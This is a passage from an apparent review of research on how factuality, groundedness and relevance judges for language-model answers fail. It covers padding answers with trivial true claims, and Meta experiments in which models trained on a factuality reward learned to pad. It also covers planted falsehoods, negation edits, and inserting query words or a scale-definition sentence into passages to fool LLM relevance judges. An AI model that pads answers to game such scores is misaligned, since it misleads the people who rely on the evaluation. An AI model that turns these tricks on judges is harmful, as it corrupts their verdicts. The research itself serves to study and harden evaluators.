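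Suppose a biography makes ten claims and five are supported. Its score is 5/10, or 0.50. If the writer adds ten trivial truths, such as that the person had a name and lived on Earth, the score becomes 15/20, or 0.75. In general, adding k supported claims to an answer with s supported claims out of n gives

(s + k) / (n + k)

and reaching a target score t takes

k = (t × n − s) / (1 − t)

added claims. The biography needs 7 to pass a mark of 0.7 and 40 to reach 0.9. Padding is therefore cheap for a short answer near the pass mark and expensive for one that aims at a nearly perfect score. It would also be obvious to anyone who looked at the number of unsupported claims, which stays at five throughout.

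Min and colleagues disclosed both features that make this possible. They assume that all claims are equally important, and their definition doesn't penalise an answer for leaving things out. They advise reporting the score alongside the average number of claims and the share of questions the model declined.

The original human version of FActScore also had a safeguard against irrelevant claims. Annotators could label a claim irrelevant, and the published totals show that such claims counted against the score. For PerplexityAI, a search-based system, the labels were 64.9% supported, 11.1% unsupported and 14.8% irrelevant, and the remainder represents refusals. The reported score is

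64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1 + 14.8) = 71.5%

Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise the score to 85.4%. Some of these claims depended on an earlier false one, but PerplexityAI had copied many from search results that had little to do with the person.

The automatic version lacks this safeguard. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false, so a true but irrelevant claim raises the score. The best automatic variants came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but Min and colleagues evaluated ordinary, unpadded biographies.

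### Counting only some of the claims

To test how much padding could raise factuality scores, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to write biographies made up of trivial truths, or of one easy fact paraphrased many times. One model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and contains little information about most people. Its trivial biographies got a FActScore of 82.2%, while ordinary biographies from the much more capable Mistral-7B got 54.0%.

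Their remedy, CORE, works between the two usual steps. After a language model has split the answer into claims, CORE decides which ones are worth checking. It gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log P(claim, given what is true of almost anyone)

The condition consists of statements such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes", which a user can write by hand or generate with a language model. A trained model estimates each claim's probability under that condition. A claim with probability 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with probability 0.02 gets about 3.9. CORE can also subtract a small constant from each weight, so the most obvious claims get negative weights and drop out.

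A second model checks every pair of claims to see whether one implies the other, and CORE never keeps both if so. Among the sets of claims that meet this rule, it picks the one with the greatest total weight. It also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because splitting an answer into claims can introduce mistakes.

An answer might claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, that it opened in the nineteenth century and that it is a structure. The first claim implies the second and is more specific, so CORE drops the second. It gives the third almost no weight. The evaluator then checks one claim instead of three, and the other two don't raise the answer's score.

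Jiang and colleagues also used padding to hide deliberate errors. They took biographies written by Mistral-7B, extracted the supported claims and had GPT-3.5 falsify each one with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the results into readable text, and the researchers then added increasing numbers of trivial or repetitive sentences. With fewer than ten such sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones on FActScore. With CORE, the corrupted biographies' scores stayed fairly stable and never exceeded those of the clean versions.

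The table shows the scores for complete texts from Mistral-7B, first without CORE and then with it. SAFE is a metric similar to FActScore that checks claims against web search results.

| Text and metric | Ordinary (%) | Trivial (%) | Repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
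| Places, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medical answers, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

CORE restored the ordinary texts to the highest score in every row. Their scores usually fell only a little, but the medical answers lost 12 points. CORE may discard useful claims in that field, or the claims it discards may have been the easy ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because Jiang and colleagues tested whether the scores followed a sensible pattern and did not have people label the claims.

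The padding in these tests was also crude, because the models had learned to write text that scores well on FActScore, not to get past CORE. A specific fact about Tokyo Tower is neither trivial nor repetitive, so the basic version of CORE would give it full weight in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. Jiang and colleagues offer a version that multiplies each weight by a language model's yes-or-no verdict on relevance, but its result then depends on another judge. They also note that CORE is only as good as the models that estimate probability and implication, and that other kinds of padding may still work.

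Other proposals change how claims count towards the score. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) weights claims by importance. The binary reward that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses as a baseline penalises a response for any factual inconsistency, so extra true claims can't make up for a false one. But an all-or-nothing score can't distinguish an answer with one error from one with ten.

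### When a model trains on the score

A model trained on a claim ratio may learn to pad its answers without being told to. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in early experiments at Meta. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

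They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of a reward based on VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
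| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| The same, plus a bonus for detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| The same, plus a bonus for relevance instead | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |

The model with the highest share of supported claims had the lowest win rate. On inspection, Chen and colleagues found that true but general statements, mostly irrelevant to the question, had inflated its score. Padding accounted for only part of the improvement, because all three trained models also made fewer than half as many unsupported claims as the original model, which is a real gain if VeriScore's verdicts are right.

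The relevance bonus added 0.1 to the reward whenever a language model preferred the new answer to one from the original model. It lowered accuracy only slightly and raised the win rate above 50%. But Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the bonus when they trained the same base model with and without it. Their runs had only about a tenth as many training steps, so they may have been too short to show a benefit.

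Their outputs show that a response can earn a high factuality reward without answering the question. In the run without the relevance bonus, the model had to write a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez. It said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factual part of the reward, the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, was 0.93. That score requires at least 13 claims, nearly all of them supported.

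Repetition also raised scores. In a biography by a model trained with another method, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims. In other cases, it counted bare song titles as claims.

Models also pad their answers without such training. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from biographies, the share of supported claims fell by 6.8 percentage points for the original model, a larger drop than for any model they had trained. A groundedness or factuality ratio can therefore overrate a system even if nobody has tried to influence the score.

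The filter that removed these claims was itself a language model, and it removed too many. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 300 claims. Where their labels agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims the filter kept as relevant, but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. The fall of 6.8 points is thus an upper bound, and an evaluator that relied on this filter would score some good answers too low.

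### Supported claims in a false paragraph

An answer can also get a perfect ratio without any padding and still mislead the reader. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-13b-chat, which combines the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of an American football figure of the same name (1970). Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the FActScore is 100%, although the man in the biography never existed.

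Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people, and had five models write biographies from retrieved passages, as in RAG. Their corrected metric, D-FActScore, groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against a single person's Wikipedia page. In the human evaluation, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for two open models, Llama-13b-chat and Tulu.

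These are older models, and newer ones may confuse namesakes less often. But the metric is flawed whichever model is used. A groundedness judge that checks each claim against all the retrieved passages will approve text that combines facts about two people whenever the search returns pages about both.

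## Do judges notice small edits that change the facts?

Suppose the Eiffel Tower answer gives the opening year as 1899 instead of 1889. This one-digit change makes the claim unsupported, false and inconsistent with the reference answer. The answer's groundedness should fall from 0.67 to 0.33. If the judge's rating stays the same, a bad answer passes, which is also what an attacker wants when adding an inflating phrase.

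Even without an attacker, a judge will encounter small factual errors, because language models get dates, names and numbers wrong by themselves. Catching such errors is the main reason to run a groundedness judge, so a judge that misses them is useless even if it is unaffected by every string and phrase in the previous two sections. Several studies have tested for this with label-changing edits, like the reversed answers that Dev and colleagues used, but on tasks closer to RAG.

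### A false fact planted in the passages

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted one false fact in the passages for each of 300 questions. The questions came from GaRAGe, a dataset with human-written answers and passages that people had labelled as useful or not. For each question, a language model picked a claim that the answer depended on, replaced it with a plausible falsehood, and rewrote every passage that stated or implied the original claim. This changed one or two passages for 57% of the questions, and at most 14 for any question.

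Three models (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then answered the unchanged questions from the altered passages. The same three models judged all the answers against the original passages, without being told what had changed. An edit could therefore affect a judge's rating only by changing the answer.

One question asks how Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league. The original passages report a 48% rise, and the altered ones report 35%. Given the altered passages, GPT-5.4 answered that attendance rose 35% to 2,353,735, the highest in 22 seasons. Only the 35% figure differs from the original passages. When Gemini 3.5 Flash judged its own answer to the question, it caught the error and pointed out that the source gives 48%.

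Each edit had to pass five checks:

- The new value is of the same type as the old one and fits the grammar.
- A faithful answer would change as a result.
- Every altered passage supports the new claim, and none still supports the old one.
- The old value and any clues to it are gone.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

The main results use the 275 questions that passed all five. The table shows how often each judge flagged an answer that had adopted the planted falsehood.

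| Judge | Answers by GPT-5.4 (%) | Answers by Grok 4.3 (%) | Answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

Overall, the judges caught 83% of these answers. When they flagged an error, they nearly always cited a rewritten passage, so they were rarely right by luck. They were no more lenient on their own answers than other judges were on those same answers. They caught only 67% of the answers that gave both the true value and the false one, although with 45 such answers the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 79%.

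A human reviewer checked nine of the apparent misses and confirmed six. In the other three, the answer hadn't really adopted the falsehood, so the true detection rate may be somewhat higher than 83%.

### Why an agreement score would mislead here

Raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge when nearly every statement it reads is supported, as in the study by Rehman and colleagues. Selvam and Ghosh avoid this problem because just over half of their answers contain a known error, but raw agreement would still be misleading. The judges' flags match the study's labels in 82% of verdicts. Of the 441 mismatches, 232 are missed errors and 209 look like false alarms, which would suggest that the judges err about equally in both directions.

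The reviewer examined 25 of the apparent false alarms and found that none was clearly a false alarm. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error. For example, an answer about American lease accounting avoided the planted claim but credited a rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), when the passage attributes it to another body. The label recorded only whether the answer had adopted the planted falsehood, but the judges' instructions were to flag any error, so an agreement score would have penalised them for correctly flagging other errors. The reviewed cases weren't a random sample, but they suggest that most of these judges' mistakes were missed errors.

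The test also favours the judges because the planted value usually conflicts with the truth as well as with the passages, so a judge that relied on what it learned in training could still flag it. Most of the edits swapped a name, a number or a date, and only 15 of the 300 changed a negation or a word such as "may".

### Damage in measured steps

A judge can notice that an answer is wrong but still fail to distinguish one error from five. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. Its 2025 experiments used ratings of correctness against a reference answer, not groundedness.

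They took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset. A language model paraphrased each answer (version A0) and then introduced errors in four rounds (A1 to A4), each round keeping the errors from the one before. One answer describes Independence Day in the United States:

| Version | Some of the new errors |
|---|---|
| A0 | None |
| A1 | The Declaration of Independence dates from August 5, not July 4 |
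| A2 | The year is 1781, not 1776 |
| A3 | The federal holiday is an "unofficial event" |
| A4 | The colonies were under Spanish rule, not British |

Six open models then graded every version from 1 to 5, using the reference answer. For comparison, the researchers ran the Ragas factual correctness metric with GPT-4o mini. The metric splits the answer and the reference into claims and checks each set against the other text. A cheaper variant used an open model to split the texts and a small natural language inference model to check the claims.

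Two statistics show how well the scores follow the damage. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of versions and asks only whether the scores put them in the right order:

tau = (pairs where the worse version scores higher − pairs where it scores lower) / all pairs

Five versions make ten pairs. If a judge grades them 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, from least to most damaged, nine pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so tau is −0.9, where −1 is perfect. Pearson correlation also depends on how much the score drops between versions. Scores of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 have a tau of −1, but their Pearson correlation with the level of damage is only −0.88, because most of the drop comes at the first step.

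| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grade | Prometheus 2 (7 billion parameters) | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Direct grade | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Direct grade | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Direct grade | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Direct grade | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Direct grade | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims, checked by inference model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
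| Claims, checked by inference model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims, Ragas | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Every claim-based method did better than every direct judge. The choice of models could explain part of the gap, since none of the direct judges was GPT-4o mini. But Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups, and it did better when it only had to split the text into claims. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade against a rubric, did worst, often marking down correct answers and missing errors.

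Gharsallah and colleagues suggest that an explicit procedure is more reliable than a generative model's direct grade. Two features of the test's design could also explain the result. First, a direct judge has only five whole-number grades for five versions, and it fails to rank any pair it grades the same, while a share of claims can take many values. Second, each round of edits alters a similar number of facts, which suits the claim-based methods because a claim ratio counts facts. By A4, about a fifth of the facts were intact, and the Ragas score had fallen to about 0.2.

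A direct judge may instead give some facts more weight than others, which is sometimes reasonable. The question behind the Independence Day example was "Who did the United States win its independence from?" Versions A1 to A3 still give the right answer, Britain, and only A4 changes it. A judge that gave the first three similar grades and A4 a much lower one would have a poor correlation, but its grades would make sense for that question. The judges' rubric covered every essential point in the reference, so they were still supposed to consider the other errors, though "essential" is open to interpretation.

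### When is a direct judge good enough?

Other evidence favours prompted judges. For example, GPT-4o mini performed strongly in the study by Ramprasad and Wallace, and GPT-4o did well with whole summaries in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues.

These results are compatible with the graded test because they measure something different. Tamber and colleagues asked whether a summary contained any error, which is the decision a developer makes when blocking bad answers. A correlation over five levels of damage is weak evidence of how well a judge makes that decision. A judge that gave every undamaged answer a 5 and every damaged answer a 2 would be a perfect filter but have a mediocre correlation. Gharsallah and colleagues also point out that they didn't test edits that leave the facts unchanged, and that a metric can track real damage closely and still be vulnerable to padding.

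Counting claims therefore seems the better way to measure how much of an answer is wrong. The argument for it is weaker when the goal is to detect any error at all, or when someone has a reason to pad the answer.

The graded test probably overstates what a direct judge could do in a live RAG system, because the judges had a reference answer. Gharsallah and colleagues chose this setup because judges had been most reliable with it in an earlier benchmark, FBI. Across all of FBI's setups, judges missed on average more than half of the deliberate drops in quality.

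### Negations and hedges

Changing a number keeps a sentence's structure intact, and adding "not", "barely" or "many doubt that" can reverse a claim while keeping every name and number. *AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) tested groundedness evaluators on edits of this kind.

Their method edits a graph of the claim's meaning, called an Abstract Meaning Representation. For "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", the graph has a node for the event of opening, with arrows to the tower and the date. GPT-4o turns the claim into this graph, changes one part of it, and writes a new sentence from the result. Attaching a negative marker to the event gives "The Eiffel Tower did not open in 1889", while attaching a source gives "According to historians, the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". With the graph, the researchers can control the kind of change and report results for each kind.

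The evaluator receives a claim and a piece of evidence, and answers SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o also checked that each edit had the intended effect, but this check was unreliable. Human annotators agreed with the label for 23 of 24 edits meant to keep the verdict the same, but only 13 of 33 meant to reverse it. The trustworthy results come from a smaller set of 200 edited claims, which the researchers corrected by hand. They made these edited claims from 20 claims in FEVER 2.0, a collection of deliberately difficult claims about facts in Wikipedia.

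The table averages the accuracy figures for six kinds of edit that do not change the verdict (such as adding a topic or a source) and five that reverse it (negations and expressions of doubt).

| Evaluator | Edits that keep the verdict (%) | Edits that reverse it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 68 |

GPT-4o was right on 83% of ordinary FEVER 2.0 claims but only 57% of reversed claims. With only 79 reversed claims, that second result is hard to distinguish from guessing. It did worst on expressions of doubt, getting 10 of 20 right. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer here.

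Some of these errors may come from debatable labels. One published example of a reversed claim begins "The general public doubts that", followed by a statement about a screenwriter's birth. Evidence about the birth neither supports nor refutes a claim about what the public thinks, but the evaluator must choose one or the other. Labels for the edits in the first column can also be debatable. One example adds "according to industry insiders" to a claim about a film company, and Dhole and colleagues count the verdict as unchanged. A strict groundedness judge could fairly object that the evidence mentions no insiders.

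This objection applies less to the plainer negations, and GPT-4o still got only 11 of 17 right when the edit added a "not".

*Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (Mehta, Ojo and Curry, August 2026) found the same contrast between numbers and negations in RAG metrics. It tested the metrics on 500 edited answers covering eight kinds of linguistic change, including synonyms, word order and the passive voice. A small Llama model wrote the edits, and the researchers checked by hand whether each answer had kept its meaning. For each metric, they calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that kept its meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

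The groundedness metric had an AUC of 0.854 for numbers and 0.542 for negation. A language model that directly compared the meaning of the two answers did better on negation, at 0.695.

Simpler metrics did far worse than chance. When the edit changed a number, word overlap and embedding similarity both had an AUC of 0.111, so they usually preferred the wrong answer. This is because a wrong answer such as "It opened in 1899" shares almost every word with the correct "It opened in 1889", while a correct paraphrase such as "Its doors first opened to visitors in 1889" shares fewer. A developer who replaces a costly judge with embedding similarity would reward this kind of error.

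The 500 answers are divided among eight kinds of change and a control group, so each AUC is probably based on a few dozen answers. Even so, Mehta and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single metric works for every kind of change.

The newer judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* caught most planted facts, but it isn't clear whether they would do as well with negations. That study contained few negations, and the two studies that found judges weak on them used older or smaller models.

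### Training on the edits

Dhole and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER 2.0 claims, once with only the original claims and once with edited versions added.

| Evaluator | Training data | Edits that keep the verdict (%) | Edits that reverse it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 85 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | Original claims | 88 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | Original and edited claims | 89 | 82 |
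| Llama 3.1 8B | Original claims | 77 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original and edited claims | 81 | 73 |

Ordinary training did not improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy on reversed claims, and on one kind of negation ("barely", "hardly") it reduced the number of correct verdicts from 14 to 11 out of 20. Adding the edited claims to the training data raised that number to 16. Llama gained much less from the added claims.

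Training on edited claims helped most when human-labelled data was scarce. Training on a third of the original claims lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on unedited claims from 82.1% to 80.0%, but adding edited claims to the training data raised it to 82.9%. With all of the original claims, adding edited ones no longer improved this accuracy.

The training labels came from GPT-4o's automatic check, which people agreed with on only 13 of 33 reversals. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how this method labels expressions of doubt, which wouldn't help with errors from other sources. Dhole and colleagues also found that average accuracy on edited claims rose from 62.1% to 67.4% on a second dataset, AVERITEC, where the evidence comes from web pages. However, these claims were also labeled automatically.

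*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies the same principle to small judges across several criteria, including hallucination. It pairs a training response with another that deserves the opposite verdict, while keeping the question, criterion and any retrieved passages the same.

### When the whole answer is reversed

A weak judge can miss even large changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used 493 medical conversations from HealthBench, where doctors wrote criteria for a good reply. For each conversation, a language model wrote one reply that met a criterion and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged both replies. It should have approved the first and rejected the second.

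| Verdicts on the two replies | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Approved the good reply, rejected the bad one | 37.7 |
| Approved both | 21.7 |
| Rejected both | 22.7 |
| Rejected the good reply, approved the bad one | 17.8 |

A judge that tossed a coin for each reply would get both verdicts right in 25% of the pairs, so 37.7% is only a little better than chance. Of the individual verdicts, 60% were correct. The pair test is stricter because a judge that approves everything, or rejects everything, scores zero.

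Poor judging by Qwen2.5-7B may not fully explain the result. Mistral-7B, which wrote the replies, is also small and may not always have produced a clear violation, although the researchers inspected the pairs. They also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, so some verdicts may have changed by chance.

The researchers then kept the reply and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. In most of the other cases, the judge rejected the reply under both versions, even though a reply can't normally fail both a requirement and its opposite.

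One possible reason is that the judge reacts to how a criterion is worded. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the replies. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the replies. The judge rejected replies more often when the criterion contained words such as "not" and "fails". Some of this is legitimate, since certain criteria are harder to meet and most replies fail them. But difficulty can't explain why the judge fails the same reply on both a criterion and its reverse.

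## Can a passage be made to look relevant?

LLM judges also rate the retrieved passages themselves, and adding the user's question to an irrelevant passage can be enough to raise its relevance rating. Developers use these ratings to tell whether a poor answer comes from the search or from the model that wrote it. If the judge wrongly counts the Tokyo Tower passage as useful for the Eiffel Tower question, a search that ranked it first scores 1.0 instead of 0.5 under the formula that rewards useful passages near the top.

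### Labels from 0 to 3

Much of the research uses data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NIST's assessors read a query and a passage, then choose one of four relevance labels.

| Label | Meaning | A passage that would get it for the Eiffel Tower question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query | A recipe for onion soup |
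| 1 | It seems related but does not answer the query | "The Eiffel Tower is a famous landmark in Paris" |
| 2 | It has some answer, but one that is unclear or buried in other material | A long history of Paris that mentions the tower's height and opening |
| 3 | It is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer | The guidebook passage |

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source tool that assigns these labels with GPT-4o. The tool reproduces a method from Microsoft's Bing search engine, and the organisers of TREC's 2024 RAG track used it to evaluate retrieval. Its prompt contains the scale, the query, one passage, and instructions to consider what the searcher wants, measure how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy it is, and then give a final label. A low label may therefore reflect doubts about the source as well as a poor match, although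 trustworthiness isn't part of the scale.

Evaluators who need a yes-or-no label usually count 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant. On TREC data from 2019 to 2023, UMBRELA's yes-or-no labels had a kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 with NIST's. UMBRELA was best at recognising irrelevant passages. It matched the human label for about 75% of the passages that people had rated 0, but for only about 50% of those rated 1, 30% of those rated 2 and 45% of those rated 3.

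Some of the mismatches are human mistakes. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, a NIST assessor gave a 3 to a passage describing the Thai flag. UMBRELA gave it a 0, which seems right.

Despite these mismatches, ranking search systems by UMBRELA's labels gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the human labels. Kendall's tau was between 0.87 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. This agreement may not hold for systems that use UMBRELA to choose their own passages.

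### The query inside a nonsense passage

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) studied the errors LLMs make when judging relevance. Nine models labelled 4,222 passages from TREC's 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks, using three prompts. The basic prompt gave the scale and asked for a number. The rationale prompt also asked for an explanation. The utility prompt told the model to imagine writing a report on the subject and, like UMBRELA's prompt, to consider the searcher's intent and the passage's trustworthiness.

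The most common mistake was approving an irrelevant passage, often one that contained the query's words. For the query "business architect role definition", GPT-4 approved a passage that contains the question of what a business architect does and several similar questions, but no answers to them. On average, the passages that GPT-4o wrongly approved contained 81% of the query's words, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected. *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the longer journal version, reports that this difference was statistically significant for all nine models. The difference doesn't prove that the words caused the mistakes, because passages that share more words with a query also tend to be closer to its topic and so harder to judge.

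The researchers therefore added the query's words to passages. They built 53 passages of 100 random English words each, one for every query in the 2021 data. For each combination of model and prompt, they also took up to 50 real passages that both NIST and the model had labelled 0. They inserted the whole query at a random point or scattered its words through the passage. In another test, they began the passage with the sentence "The passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer", which repeats the scale's definition of a 3.

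The correct label is always 0, so a judge's mean absolute error is the average label it gave. The table shows this error averaged over the three prompts.

| Judge | Random words + query | Random words + query's words, scattered | Random words + assertion | Real passage + query | Real passage + query's words, scattered | Real passage + assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
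| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Command-R+ | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
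| Command-R | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.65 |

GPT-4o was the most resistant, and Command-R, from the company Cohere, was the least. A larger model wasn't always safer, since LLaMA3 70B made bigger errors than LLaMA3 8B on all four tests with the query or its words. (Claude-3 Haiku's low figures for random words are less certain, because it often failed to return a usable label for them.)

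With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26% of the random-word passages that contained the whole query. These few very bad labels account for about 70% of its average error of 0.37. With the two longer prompts, it correctly gave a 0 to 83% and 89% of the passages, so a different prompt would have prevented most of the error.

On real passages, GPT-4's label usually rose only to 1. In one example, the query asks where the Welsh language comes from and the passage is about the surname Welsh. Once the passage contains the query, a judge could reasonably say it "seems related" but doesn't answer the query, which is the definition of a 1. That reasoning doesn't justify giving random words a 3. The change from 0 to 1 has no effect if an evaluator merges those labels, but on the full scale it gives the search system some undeserved credit.

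The larger models, except Command-R+, were misled less by the assertion than by query words. With the assertion added, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude-3 Opus and LLaMA3 70B gave every random-word passage a 0, and their average scores for real passages were between 0.08 and 0.22. GPT-3.5-turbo was fairly robust to query words but often rated passages containing the assertion as relevant.

Alaofi and colleagues call the added sentence an instruction, but it is an assertion about the passage and doesn't tell the judge to do anything. The result is therefore weak evidence of how these models respond to a direct command. The sentence is still a rough control for the other tests, because it adds text without adding the query's words. On real passages, it raised LLaMA3 70B's average label by only 0.11, compared with 0.72 for the query, so the query's wording evidently caused most of the increase for that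 model. Command-R was misled even more by the assertion, so for that model the comparison can't separate the effect of the query's wording from the effect of adding text.

### Why agreement with people hid the problem

GPT-4o, GPT-4, LLaMA3 70B and Command-R+ had passed the usual test for judges by agreeing with NIST's yes-or-no labels about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies, although those studies used other collections. LLaMA3 70B agreed with the labels as well as GPT-4 did, and labelling the whole set with the basic prompt cost $2.63 instead of $29.49. But its average error on passages of random words that contained the query was nearly twice GPT-4's.

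Agreement is an average over ordinary passages, and very few of those contain a stray copy of the query. If 20 passages in 1,000 contained one and a judge got all 20 wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 2 percentage points, yet a spammer who could choose the passage would succeed every time.

An agreement figure also combines wrong approvals with wrong rejections, and these judges made far more wrong approvals. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time when it rejected a passage but only 56% when it approved one. It approved 53% of all the passages, compared with 33% for the human assessors. The 56% matters more for manipulation, because someone promoting a page needs only a wrong approval.

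Judges that agreed better with people tended to be less gullible. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between agreement (kappa) and average error was −0.68 for the query tests and −0.58 for the assertion. Squaring these shows that agreement accounts for about 46% and 34% of the variation in gullibility. Judges given the basic prompt, for example, agreed well with people but were still much easier to fool.

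Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that matching query words also sway human assessors. But a language model's mistakes can spread further when its labels are used to train rerankers. Bing does this, Alaofi and colleagues note, although it monitors the quality of those labels against trusted ones. A reranker trained on labels inflated by query words may learn to rank passages higher for containing those words.

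### Unrelated sentences in relevant passages

The opposite edit adds unrelated sentences to a passage that answers the query. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) compared this with adding the query to random passages. They used 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks to test five retrievers, four rerankers and two judges. The judges used the same basic prompt as in the 2024 study. The unrelated sentences came from a large collection of web passages and could be on any topic.

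Retrievers and rerankers rank passages, while judges label them, so they need different measures of success. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of edited passages that were ranked first or labelled 3. The second is the percentage that were ranked in the top five or labelled at least 2. All the edits are at the start of the passage.

| Model | Random passage + query once | Random passage + query three times | Relevant passage + unrelated sentence |
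|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large (retriever) | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 8.7 / 56.3 |
| MonoT5-large (reranker) | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 42.1 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.2 / 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (judge) | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 22.6 / 59.5 |

Repeating the query worked well on the retriever and the reranker but had almost no effect on the judges. This fits GPT-4o's strong results in the earlier study, where its few errors on real passages averaged well below 1. An irrelevant page that repeats the query might therefore get through the search but fail the relevance check.

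The last column is harder to interpret because the edited passage still answers the question. A reader can still find the tower's height and opening date in the guidebook passage after someone adds a sentence advertising cheap saffron. Under the scale's definitions, this passage should get a 2 because it now mixes the answer with extraneous information. Tamber and Lin count a 2 as a successful attack, but the 97.9% mostly shows that GPT-4o can still find an answer. The 53.2% is a better measure of error, and the errors are usually one grade.

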